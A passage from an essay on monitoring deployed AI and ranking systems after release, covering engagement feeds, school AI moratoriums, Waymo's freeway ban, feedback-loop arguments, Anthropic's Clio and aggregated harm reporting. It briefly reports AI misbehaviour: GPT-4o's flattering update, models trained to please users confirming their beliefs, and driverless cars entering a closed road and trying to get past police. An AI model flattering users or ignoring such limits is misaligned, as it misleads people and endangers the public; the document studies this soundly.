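Political parties have an interest in blaming an algorithm for their own tone, and the published extracts give no estimate of how much angrier the feed became. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had deeper historical roots and that it was testing ways to show less political content. Still, its researchers described publishers learning what the ranking rewarded and making more of it, which is the kind of adaptation that performative prediction would lead one to expect.

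Facebook had not abandoned its old conception of success. Slashdot's *WSJ* (2021) quotes the Journal's finding that Zuckerberg resisted some proposed fixes because he feared people would engage less with Facebook. By the single-case test, an angry quarrel still met the engagement standard the company was using, even though it failed the one Facebook had announced.

A later audit of Twitter measured some of what Facebook's staff had described on their own platform. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 users in February 2023. For each user, software collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

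Tweets in Twitter's ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Users liked the ranked feed's tweets very slightly better overall (by 0.06), but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed (by 0.18). Earlier experiments inside Twitter had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets they wanted.

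One remedy is to ask people what they want to see and rank by their answers. Milli and colleagues simulated this by re-sorting each user's twenty or so tweets. Anger and hostility fell, but mostly because tweets from the other side disappeared, along with attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. What people say they want may therefore be a good proxy for how pleasant a feed is to its user, but a bad one for whether the public hears opposing views. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided much of this problem in the simulation.

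The pool of tweets was small, and half of it came from the engagement ranking, so a platform with millions of posts to choose from might do better. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. A single sitting also doesn't show lasting harm, and experiments on Facebook and Instagram found that the platforms' ranking algorithms had no significant effect on how much users disliked the other side over periods of up to three months.

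### When people use a system for something else

Chatterji and colleagues documented that ChatGPT's users are turning from paid work to other purposes, and a standard written for office tasks can be wrong for their new requests. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula wants the formula, but someone who asks whether to leave her boyfriend should get help thinking it through. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that ChatGPT should not answer that question for her. A direct answer that pleased her would meet the office standard but not this one, so what counts as success has changed with the new use.

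In the same August 2025 statement, OpenAI says it generally judges success more by whether users leave having done what they came for than by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and hopes that people ChatGPT helps will subscribe. OpenAI treats return visits as evidence of usefulness, but they can equally be evidence of dependence, since a pupil who can no longer do her homework without a chatbot will come back every evening.

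By July 2026 OpenAI was also describing success in terms of money. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), which Sarah Friar wrote for finance chiefs and other business leaders, proposes "Useful Intelligence per Dollar". Its central quantity is the cost of a successful task:

cost per successful task = full cost of the work ÷ number of tasks that meet the quality bar

The full cost of using a model includes staff time, checking and repeated attempts, so a model with a lower price can cost more overall. Suppose a support team receives 1,000 queries, and each one the model cannot resolve takes £4 of staff time. If a model costs £50 and resolves 600 queries, the total is £1,650, or £1.65 per query. If another costs £300 and resolves 900, the total is £700, or 70p per query.

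This is a better measure than licences sold or active users, which Friar says the software market relied on for years. But the buyer still has to define "done". If a query counts as resolved when the customer stops writing, the successes will include customers who gave up.

The August 2025 statement describes success for the user and, through return visits and subscriptions, for OpenAI, while the July 2026 statement describes success for the business that pays. The later statement doesn't withdraw the earlier one, so this is not evidence that OpenAI replaced one definition of success with another. But the two kinds of success can conflict when the user is an employee. A firm may get more reports per dollar while its junior analysts stop learning how to write them, as the Turkish pupils stopped learning from practice. Neither statement includes a measure of effects on people who neither use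 ChatGPT nor pay for it.

### When values change

A standard can also become outdated while the system and its uses stay the same. Van der Weij and colleagues define values as beliefs about what is good or desirable, and describe several ways they change. New values emerge, as sustainability did for energy technology. A familiar value can also become relevant to a technology for the first time. Engineers designed wind turbines for sustainability, and health became a concern when studies linked the noise to problems among people living nearby. The relative importance of values can also change, as in car design.

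The meaning of a value may change too. People once understood privacy largely in terms of space, such as having a room of one's own, and now commonly understand it in terms of data. When a few people tried out Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in camera, others felt that it invaded their privacy even when it wasn't recording, so perfect data protection would not have met their concern. Van der Weij and colleagues describe a more modest change, which they call specification. For example, the European Union's ban on battery cages for hens turned a concern for animal welfare into a new design requirement, without necessarily changing what anyone meant by welfare.

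They recommend designs that remain good enough under several sets of values. Suppose one design scores 9 out of 10 by today's values and 3 by the values people may hold in ten years, while a plainer one scores 7 and 6. They would choose the plainer design because it averages 6.5 and the first averages 6. Because it is hard to guess which values to include, they also want designers to keep monitoring values after release.

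A survey can mislead us about what people value. In *Understanding value change*, Van de Poel (2022) distinguishes what individuals believe to be good from what they think everyone else believes. A group can follow a norm that most members privately reject, because each expects the others to disapprove of anyone who breaks it. He cites surveys from several countries where female genital cutting is widespread although few people support it. Likewise, in an office where everyone praises the new AI assistant in meetings, private interviews might reveal different opinions from a show of hands.

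Van de Poel also distinguishes whether values have changed from whether they should have. If people care less about privacy after years of using a chatbot, that does not by itself entitle the developer to collect more data. The problem is harder when the chatbot helped change their minds.

### A ban, a retreat and another ban

The two largest school districts in the United States have repeatedly changed their standard for AI. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York blocked it in January 2023. By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor was ready to embrace it, and by August Los Angeles was considering a more permissive policy. In September 2026 both districts announced new restrictions.

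New York's one-year moratorium covers generative AI that pupils use themselves, from preschool to eighth grade. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) puts the number of pupils in these grades at nearly 600,000, or two-thirds of the total. Up to 50,000 high school students may take part in teacher-supervised pilots of five AI programs. Teachers can still use AI for planning, and exceptions to the moratorium include pupils with disabilities and English learners.

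The city gave its reasons at a press conference, recorded in the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026). Chancellor Kamar Samuels said that children learn by struggling with hard problems and getting them wrong, and that this struggle is itself the learning. That is a different standard from good marks in a later exam. GPT Tutor did no detectable harm to exam marks, so it would meet an exam standard that required only no loss, but it could still fail Samuels's if its hints spared pupils the struggle. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said that the schools' purpose was their students, whereas the AI companies' purpose was to make a profit.

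Mamdani also said he had yet to see a study showing benefits for elementary and middle school pupils, apart from industry-sponsored research. The evidence from schools is thin on both benefits and harms. Bastani and colleagues found harm among pupils in grades nine to eleven, but New York's moratorium doesn't cover those grades, and its pilots include them. The case for the moratorium therefore depends less on trial results than on a view of childhood and on who should have to prove what before a product enters a classroom.

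In Los Angeles the moratorium covers every pupil on district devices until further notice. Senior administrators imposed it on their own authority, in the spirit of the school board's vote in June to limit screen time. Board members learned of it at a committee meeting, as did parents who had come to demand a moratorium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD adopts moratorium on student AI use* (2026). One board member had thought last year's policy still applied. Another did not object to the moratorium but was uneasy that it hadn't come from the board.

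So many reversals in under four years probably had less to do with changing values than with districts gaining experience with the tools and organised parents gaining influence. A New York council member said he had received dozens of complaints in the previous year about children talking to AI programs to learn to read. Van de Poel reports estimates that cultural values take 50 to 100 years to change, and a theory that they shift mainly as one generation replaces another, though he also cites studies that found faster change after shocks such as the pandemic.

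In New York, a coalition of students, teachers, parents and outside experts will assess the moratorium and the pilots during the school year and publish recommendations. The end of the year is therefore an update trigger, an event set in advance that forces a review, although setting a date does not settle how the city should decide.

Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Envisioning Communities*, would go further and let the communities that an AI system affects define what counts as good. They object to standards that add up benefits across everyone, because the total can rise while a minority loses. In the city with the benefits adviser, 50 more awards a month to younger residents would hide the 34 that older residents had lost. They would instead ask what people are actually able to do and be, with particular attention to those who have least. They accept that communities contain several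 viewpoints, which somebody has to reconcile. In schools, for example, parents, teachers and pupils may all count as the affected community, and they may want different things.

### Waymo's crash record and the closed freeway

Different parties can also judge the same system by different standards at the same time. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. On 11 November 2026 California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) covers both the crash data and the freeway incidents, including Waymo's statement that the incidents caused no collisions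 or injuries.

The crash figure comes from the company, but even a perfectly accurate one would not capture what happened at the closure. A car that drives through a closed road without hitting anyone adds miles but no crashes, so it very slightly improves the crash rate. California was judging whether a car stays out of a closed road and stops where the police are stopping traffic. A car could always do both and still injure too many people elsewhere.

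Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, while continuing to provide more than half a million rides a week on city streets. California had not disputed that the cars crash less often. In effect, it treated proper conduct at a closure as a condition of using the freeway, one that a good safety record could not offset.

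## The argument for a standing feedback loop, and the objections to it

A standing feedback loop is one that somebody funds and runs for as long as a system is in use, rather than one set up after a scandal. The argument for having one rests on five premises:

1. Some important effects of a deployed system appear only when many people use it, or use it for a long time.
2. Nobody can forecast these effects well enough before release.
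3. Early detection leaves time to correct them.
4. The launch standard may itself be wrong.
5. Sales, press coverage and lawsuits are too slow or too selective to do the job.

If all five hold, somebody should deliberately keep looking for such effects and have the power to change the system or the standard. A feedback loop would be unnecessary if developers could forecast perfectly and settle everything before release, and if nobody could correct anything afterwards, it would only record the damage.

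### Harmless outputs that add up to harm

A developer might reply to the first premise that harmful effects must come from harmful outputs, so better-behaved models would remove them. This is one hope behind alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions or values. In *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) answer with the example of an agency that has to consider public comments on a proposed regulation. A toxic comment is a fault in the model that wrote it, but a million AI-written comments can paralyse the agency even if every one is polite, coherent and within policy. Ten staff who each read 50 comments a day would need 2,000 working days, or about eight years, to read them all.

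In the paper's closest real case, activists flooded local offices with public records requests after the 2020 US election, and Maricopa County had to divert staff from running elections. The activists didn't need AI to do this. The case shows that a flood of requests can disrupt a public office, but not how often AI causes one.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that well-aligned systems can form a badly behaved group. He cites an experiment in which teams of AI agents met business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethics. He concedes that none of the studies he cites established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. Defining an aligned system as one whose consequences are all good would make alignment sufficient, but nobody could check for it before release.

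Alignment methods can even contribute to the problem. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of training a model to satisfy its users, which can lead it to confirm whatever they already believe.

These papers all support the first premise, as does *Reality Check*, in which Schwartz and colleagues argue for measuring second-order effects directly. *Reality Check* also partly supports the premise about forecasting, because it explains why fixed test questions miss what people do with the answers. Großmann supports both that premise and the one about the launch standard, and *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* bears on the premise about markets. None of these papers shows that a correction would arrive in time. They are position papers and argue mainly from mechanisms and examples, so they make the premises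 plausible but don't measure how often they hold.

### Simulation and staged release

Better forecasting might make a standing loop unnecessary. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, propose a way to project how a model's advice could spread through society over time. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* recommends simulating risks to institutions before they materialise. The flood of comments is a good candidate for simulation, since an agency could send itself a million synthetic comments and see what fails. So the second premise is false if it means that nobody can foresee anything.

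Simulations of people are less reliable than simulations of paperwork. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using simulated societies to generate hypotheses and run pre-tests, but not to replace field experiments. In one simulation it describes, agents began volunteering to help one another although nobody had designed them to. A researcher can't learn from the simulation alone whether the residents of a real city would do the same.

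A staged release uses real people, but what it can detect depends on its design. Suppose a charity's advice desk has 500 visitors a month and closes if it has fewer than 400. Suppose 40 per cent of visitors stop coming once they can use the city's AI benefits adviser. If the city opens the adviser to a random tenth of residents, the desk loses 20 visitors and stays open. If everyone gets access, it loses 200 and closes. The city could have predicted the closure from the pilot only if somebody had measured the lost visits and asked the charity how many it could lose without closing.

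The city could instead open the adviser to everyone in one district. If that district had its own desk of the same size, the desk would close, and the city would find out before extending the adviser to other districts. This would be better, but a pilot in one district still misses effects that cross district lines or take years. Schwartz and colleagues propose field tests in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system over days or weeks under protected conditions. They accept that even results from thousands of people do not automatically provide knowledge about democracy or the economy.

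Staged release also works only if somebody examines the results of each stage before the next one begins. It is therefore a feedback loop that starts early. That is a good reason to begin the loop early, but it still needs to continue after the last stage.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The premises about forecasting and timely correction are in tension. In 1980 David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, argued that a technology is easy to control while its effects are unknown and hard to control once they are known, a problem now called Collingridge's dilemma. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could anticipate the air pollution. Today the pollution is easy to measure, but cars are hard to change because so many other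 things depend on them.

Collingridge thought it hopeless to predict a technology's effects early, so he concentrated on keeping technologies easy to change. He called a decision corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little lasting damage. A feedback loop helps people discover mistakes. But Genus and Stirling object in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later writers often reduce his advice to monitoring and correcting errors. Collingridge also wanted societies to keep alternatives available and to avoid large, expensive systems that take years to build, such as nuclear power stations.

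The software in a deployed AI system can be easier to correct than the system's social effects. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after widespread reports that the model had become too flattering, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recount. The city can restore last month's version of its adviser in an afternoon, but it can't as easily bring back a charity's volunteers or the lease on the charity's office.

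Deployment can also remove the people who would have noticed a problem. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that the most serious AI failure may be the erosion of people's means of detecting, contesting and correcting errors. If the council closes its counter because fewer people come in, it loses the clerk who would have noticed people giving up.

A feedback loop therefore avoids the dilemma quite well for a model's replies, but only partly for the habits and institutions that form around them. To do better, the city would have to pay for alternatives it may not need, such as keeping the charity's desk open while it studies the effects.

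Croy's main objection is that if nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have budgeted for monitoring it, and the mistakes that monitoring finds may turn out to be trivial. Suppose monitoring costs the city £40,000 a year and would reveal a fault like the adviser's list of eleven documents six months sooner. At 90 missing claims a month and £300 a claim, residents would gain £162,000. The monitoring pays for itself if such a fault occurs about once every four years, but at launch the city doesn't know how often to expect one.

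Croy answers that for most technologies, people are neither completely ignorant of the effects nor certain to learn of them too late. People could foresee much more about the electric car in 1990 than about the car in 1908, because they had lived with cars for decades. Likewise, a council can study what happened when other services moved online. So the argument needs forecasts good enough to suggest where to look and roughly how much to spend, but not so good that looking becomes unnecessary. Forecasts for most AI products seem to fit that description.

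### When correction comes too late

Early detection is useful only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to repair < time until the effect becomes hard to reverse

Suppose the charity decides whether to renew its lease ten months after the adviser's launch. If the city notices the fall in visits after four months, takes two more to decide and another three to send money, help arrives in month nine, before the charity decides. If the city relies on an annual report, it learns about the fall only after the desk has closed.

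Some harms leave officials almost no time to respond. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares them to a pandemic, in which closing borders works best early, when officials know least. For example, if officials can contain at most 10,000 cases of a harm that doubles every month, and they first notice it at 1,000 cases, they have a little over three months to act. After six months, there would be 64,000 cases. Other harms are permanent from the start. A developer who publishes a model for anyone to download can't recall the copies, even after learning of a problem quickly.

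For such harms, this argument justifies precaution, meaning restrictions imposed before the evidence is complete. A feedback loop cannot replace those restrictions, but somebody still has to find out whether they were too strict or too weak. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends acting on the best available evidence, stating the uncertainties, monitoring outcomes and revising the controls. New York's one-year moratorium on AI in schools, with its planned assessment, roughly follows that pattern.

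Evidence from other industries gives some support for a feedback loop when people can reverse the harms. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) reports that accident investigation by transport safety boards sharply reduced deaths, though only in high-income countries, and that incident reporting in healthcare works best when paired with standard corrective actions. But a gradual change in where people turn for help has no date, and some people may welcome it, whereas everyone recognises a plane crash as a harm and knows when it happened.

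Time also doesn't help an organisation that won't act. Mark Zuckerberg resisted some fixes to Facebook's ranking even after staff had reported the problems. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge identified competition as one of the obstacles, because rivals can become so intent on improving the same technology that they stop considering alternatives.

### A standard the system can shift

Großmann gives another reason to doubt the launch standard. He argues that an AI system can change the preferences and values people later use to judge it, an effect he calls performative target shift. For instance, widespread use of AI might make people more willing to let it act for them.

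This argument also counts against the feedback loop. If a chatbot gradually makes people comfortable with letting it decide things for them, surveys will show rising satisfaction. An operator who updates the standard to match will then approve of whatever the chatbot has done to its users. The operator can reduce this risk by keeping a record of the standard used at launch, reporting results against both standards and surveying people who don't use the system. When the two sets of results conflict, people still have to debate which standard is right. The premise therefore justifies reopening the standard, but not leaving the decision to the operator alone.

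### Customers, journalists and courts

A free-market objection is that society will adapt without any special mechanism. People will abandon bad products, develop new habits of trust and sue when they are harmed, much as institutions eventually adjusted to the printing press. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply that, with AI, society has only years to make adjustments that once took decades. That may be right, but they give little evidence for this timescale. A better reply concerns who notices the effects and who bears them.

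Customers can reject a product only for faults they notice. The Turkish pupils who used GPT Base did not realise that it had set them back, so they had no reason to stop using it. A charity's clients never chose the city's adviser, so they can't switch to another. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* argues that consumer choice and voting could lose force as AI replaces human work and thought. This is a forecast, but if it is correct, the market will become a weaker check as AI spreads.

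Public complaint worked against GPT-4o's flattery, which users could see in their own conversations. It worked much less well at Facebook, where more than three and a half years passed between the ranking change and the Wall Street Journal's report on its effects. The reporters' story also depended on Facebook's own research into those effects.

Lawsuits have a different weakness, Großmann notes, because negligence depends on what was knowable at the time of an action, not on how it turned out. People harmed by an effect that nobody could have foreseen may have no claim, and an operator may have a reason not to investigate its system's effects. Some losses are also too small for anyone to sue over, even if millions of people suffer them. A feedback loop would strengthen liability by making more effects knowable. The fifth premise holds best for effects that are gradual or thinly spread, or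 that fall on people who aren't customers. Ordinary complaints may be enough for a visible fault in a popular product.

### Monitoring as surveillance

Someone who accepts all five premises might still reject the conclusion, because monitoring a system means monitoring the people who use it. Stein and Dunlop, who want much more monitoring, warn that government scanning of people's chats with AI would limit political freedom. Some companies already scan chats to find and remove state-backed hackers, and a government could use similar tools to find critics.

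Narrower methods exist. Stein and Dunlop point out that credit card companies send anonymised payment data to Britain's Office for National Statistics, which uses it to track the economy. They also mention proposals to monitor use only by businesses that run autonomous AI agents or work in high-risk industries. The best evidence is often outside the chats. To learn whether advice desks are closing, for example, the city needs to phone the charities rather than read residents' questions about their debts.

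The conflict is sharper for effects on individuals. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop say in *Governments Need to Increase and Interconnect Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that assessments of AI's impact need evidence that use causes the effects. To find out whether months of chatbot use make people lonelier, researchers may have to link a person's chats to information about the rest of her life. They can ask volunteers for permission, but volunteers may differ from everyone else. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists how to balance tracing a model's outputs with protecting privacy as a question that needs more research. The surveillance objection therefore rules out some ways of running a loop and may leave some effects unmeasured, which a society can reasonably accept.

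### Monitoring as an excuse for early release

A promise to monitor can also make a company less careful before release. Suppose a product has 100 faults. Thorough testing finds 90 of them, so 10 reach users. The company then adds monitoring and, feeling safer, cuts its testing, which now finds only 70. Thirty faults reach users, and if monitoring catches half, 15 remain. Users are worse off than with thorough testing alone, and they also put up with the other 15 faults until the company fixed them.

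Genus and Stirling raise a related objection to "responsible innovation", a movement to make research accountable to society. They warn that people in the movement can end up deciding how to introduce a technology that powerful interests have already chosen, when people should first ask whether to choose it. A monitoring plan can have the same effect, because it assumes the technology will be released.

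One safeguard is to set the release tests in advance and not let a company pass them by promising to monitor the product afterwards. This is too strict for effects that only wide use can reveal, because no test before release could rule them out. For those effects, a monitoring plan can count in favour of release if the harm is reversible and the company has shown that it can withdraw the product.

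### Which systems the argument covers

The argument for a standing feedback loop is strongest for a general chatbot with a billion users, because people keep finding new uses for it, its effects reach people who never use it, and its operator can change it centrally. The argument is nearly as strong for social media feeds, AI tutors used across a school district and public services such as the city's adviser. Ordinary quality control is enough for a factory camera that spots cracked bottles, because it has few users, nobody reorganises their life around it, and the manager can count the broken bottles.

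For these systems, the premises justify a standing duty to look for unplanned effects and act on them, with effort in proportion to the system's reach. Small developers may need to share the work, because Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge in *CIRCLE* that many teams could not sustain this kind of evaluation alone. The premises do not show that looking for these effects will make a system safe. Whether corrections can arrive in time is the least tested part of the argument, and the answer will vary by effect. Where the worst effects are irreversible, as with a dangerous model that anyone can download, the argument supports monitoring only alongside strict limits on release.

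## Detecting effects nobody planned to look for

A monitoring team usually begins by choosing what to count, and that choice limits what it can find. The city with the online benefits adviser noticed the fall in heating-allowance claims only because the claims office already counted claims by age. To find an effect that nobody planned to look for, a team needs records kept for another reason or written in people's own words, and a way to find patterns in them.

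Five kinds of source can help, and each misses things that another can show.

| Source | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of conversations | What people ask and how the model replies, including unexpected uses | What people do afterwards, and everyone who doesn't use the system |
| Reports from affected people | Harm in the words of those who suffered it | Harm that people don't notice or don't bother to report |
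| Fixed questions, asked repeatedly | Changes in the model's answers, including unannounced ones | What real users ask, and how the answers affect them |
| Incident databases | Serious events across many systems | How common the events are, and gradual changes |
| Surveys and social statistics | Non-users, and changes in how people live | Which system was involved, and effects on small groups |

### Clio and the analysis of conversations

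A chatbot company's fullest record of use is the conversations themselves, but they contain people's secrets and there are far too many to read. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, built to find patterns in conversations without having staff read them. Suppose a woman asks Claude to explain a letter refusing her a heating allowance. Clio would handle her conversation in five steps:

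1. A model notes attributes of the conversation, called facets, such as its topic, language and length.
2. Software turns the description of the topic into an embedding and groups it with others whose embeddings are close.
3. A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and summary, such as "understanding benefit refusals".
4. Clio arranges the groups, which can number in the thousands, into a hierarchy, so this one might sit under "government paperwork".
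5. Analysts browse the groups on a map, which they can colour by another facet, such as language.

The analysts don't have to think of benefit refusals in advance. If enough people ask about them, the group will appear anyway.

Four safeguards protect the woman's privacy. The first model leaves private details out of its description, and Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. The model that writes the group summaries also has instructions to omit private details, and another model removes any summaries that still contain them. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, no private information remained after the last step. Tamkin and colleagues present this as a test result rather than a mathematical guarantee, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines ways to extract private information from such summaries.

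In a test on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics were already known, Clio recovered the topics with 94 per cent accuracy, against 5 per cent for guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations costs about $49. In real use, Clio exposed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a reviewer reading them one at a time would have passed them all. For safety investigations like this one, Anthropic drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

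If a chatbot harms 20 people in the same unusual way, the privacy safeguards may hide the pattern from analysts, because they remove groups below a minimum size. Tamkin and colleagues also say that Clio can't prove a pattern is absent, and that it doesn't observe what people do after a conversation.

Later studies have used Clio to look for subtler effects. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that a user might come to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement or act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day could still have tens of thousands that carry this risk.

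In conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. The kind of people who leave ratings may have changed, for example, or users may have come to trust the chatbot more. These cases also received more thumbs-up ratings than average, so a team that relied on ratings would have counted them as successes.

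Privacy rules limited the study to single conversations, so it measured the potential for harm and only occasionally found evidence that harm had occurred. It also couldn't follow one person through months of use, although Sharma and colleagues expect repeated episodes to compound.

Outsiders can now study their own questions with Clio, within limits. For *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic ran the tool on 249,834 conversations from two weeks in April and May 2026. The Stanford team chose the questions and received aggregate statistics, but no conversations. They found that Claude did some teaching in 67 per cent of the conversations they could assess, but they could not tell whether users remembered what it taught a week later. An exam revealed the harm to the Turkish pupils who practised with GPT Base, which would not have been visible in their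 chats.

The Stanford team's accuracy check was also thin. For each facet, the team labelled ten public conversations by hand and compared their labels with a model's. The labels matched 56 per cent of the time at first, so the team rewrote the instructions until all ten matched. This shows that the instructions worked for those ten conversations, but not how often the model mislabelled the other quarter of a million.

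Researchers also study conversations from companies other than Anthropic in this way. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) follows conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot over time and reports only figures that cover more than 200 users.

### Reports from the people affected

Conversation analysis starts from everything people type, most of which is unremarkable. The alternative is to let people report when something has gone wrong. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism called aggregated individual reporting (AIR), which collects reports about one specific system and analyses them together, because fifty similar bad experiences are less likely to be a fluke than one.

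An AIR mechanism involves the system under evaluation, the population it affects, and an administrator. The administrator may be the system's operator, an organisation that uses it or an outsider. People report particular experiences, the administrator combines the reports over time into an evaluation of the system, and certain results of that evaluation lead to action.

One of their examples is an AI medical scribe, which listens to a doctor's appointment and drafts the notes. The hospital system is the administrator, and the healthcare workers who use the scribe are the affected population. A doctor who finds a mistake submits a report with her own description of it, the scribe's text and her edits. If many reports describe errors in medicines that patients must take on a schedule, the hospital learns that the product probably has a problem, which it couldn't conclude from one corrected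 dose. It can then tell the supplier and warn its doctors to check those instructions.

The choice of who can file reports determines which problems can be reported. In this example only healthcare workers can, so a patient who finds a drug in her notes that she has never taken has to persuade one of them to report it.

Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied feedback of this kind from a large US hospital system. It covered 50,123 appointments and 470 physicians between June 2024 and October 2025. Physicians left written comments on only 467 appointments, or 0.93 per cent. Software grouped the comments by topic, and the researchers removed 77 that had nothing to do with safety. Of the remaining 390, the largest group (72) concerned medication errors such as misspelled drug names and wrong doses.

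The next largest group, with 67 comments, was about sleep medicine. It seems to exist mainly because one sleep specialist left a lot of feedback, so its size may not mean the scribe is especially bad at sleep disorders. Another 415 physicians wrote nothing. A busy doctor may correct a note without leaving feedback, so dividing 72 by 50,123 to get 0.14 per cent of appointments is not a reliable way to estimate how often the scribe makes a medication error.

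These reports are good evidence that a type of error exists, but they don't reliably show how common it is. They can still reveal problems that no test designer would have thought to check for, such as a sleep centre's missing telephone number. Dai and colleagues suggest gathering more data on the problems that clinicians raise. The hospital, for example, could check a random sample of notes for wrong doses.

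### When one group files too many reports

An administrator can sometimes tell that one group suffers more of a harm than others without knowing how many people suffer it overall. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 users, of whom 10,000 are over 70. The administrator receives 1,000 reports of harm, and 175 come from people over 70. That group makes up 10 per cent of users but files 17.5 per cent of reports, which is 1.75 times its share of users.

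Perhaps the chatbot serves older people worse, or perhaps they are quicker to complain. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, show how to separate the two if the administrator can put a limit on how much more readily a group reports. They use two quantities. The relative risk of a group G is its rate of harm divided by the average rate. The report-to-harm ratio is the rate at which people report divided by the rate at which they suffer harm. By this definition, the rate of harm equals the reporting rate divided by the report-to-harm ratio, so

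relative risk of G = (G's reporting rate ÷ average reporting rate) × (average report-to-harm ratio ÷ G's report-to-harm ratio)

By Bayes' rule, the first bracket equals G's share of reports divided by its share of users. In the example, 1.75 per cent of people over 70 filed a report, against 1 per cent of all users, which again gives 1.75. Call the lower limit on this bracket β. If G's report-to-harm ratio is at most b times the average, the second bracket is at least 1/b. Therefore

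relative risk of G ≥ β/b

With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, the relative risk is at least 1.4. For example, if users on average file one report for every five harms, the 1,000 reports represent 5,000 harms, a rate of 5 per cent among all users. If people over 70 report 1.25 times as readily, they file one report for every four harms. Their 175 reports then represent 700 harms, a rate of 7 per cent in that age group, which is 1.4 times the overall rate.

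The administrator can't learn b from the reports. If older people report 1.75 times as readily as the average user, that explains the whole excess. b must also allow for mistaken reports, because a group that often reports harms that didn't happen will also have a high ratio.

The test can also miss a group that under-reports harm. If people over 70 suffered 1.4 times the average harm but were half as likely to report it, they would file only 7 per cent of the reports, and the chatbot would seem to harm them less than average. The older residents who gave up on the city's eleven documents might well have been such a group.

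### Testing after every report

A group's high share of reports may also be due to chance. We would expect a group with 10 per cent of users to file four of the first 40 reports, but it would file seven or more by chance about one time in ten. An administrator could wait for 1,000 reports and test once, but people would keep suffering the harm in the meantime. If she instead runs an ordinary statistical test after every report, each test adds another chance of a false alarm. When the chance is 5 per cent for a single test, it rises to about 25 per cent over 20 evenly spaced tests, and if she never stops testing, a false alarm is practically certain.

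A sequential test keeps the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit, however often somebody checks the results. One version that Dai and colleagues use works like a betting account. Suppose a group makes up 10 per cent of users, and the administrator wants to know whether it files more than 15 per cent of reports, or 1.5 times its share. The account starts with £1. In a simplified version with a fixed stake, each report from the group multiplies the balance by 1.85, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.85.

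If the group files exactly 15 per cent of reports, the average multiplier is

0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1

The account then does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches £200 is at most 1 in 200. If the group really files 30 per cent of reports, the balance typically grows by about 7 per cent per report and passes £200 after about 75 reports.

An administrator who tests 20 groups and raises an alarm when a group's account reaches £200 has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever raising a false one. With 40 groups, she would need a limit of £400 to keep the same chance, but the account would take only about ten more reports to reach it. She can therefore test many groups, which is useful when she doesn't know in advance which one is overrepresented. Among equally overrepresented groups, though, the test tends to find larger ones first, so it may take longest to detect the problem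 in a small minority.

### Vaccines and mortgages

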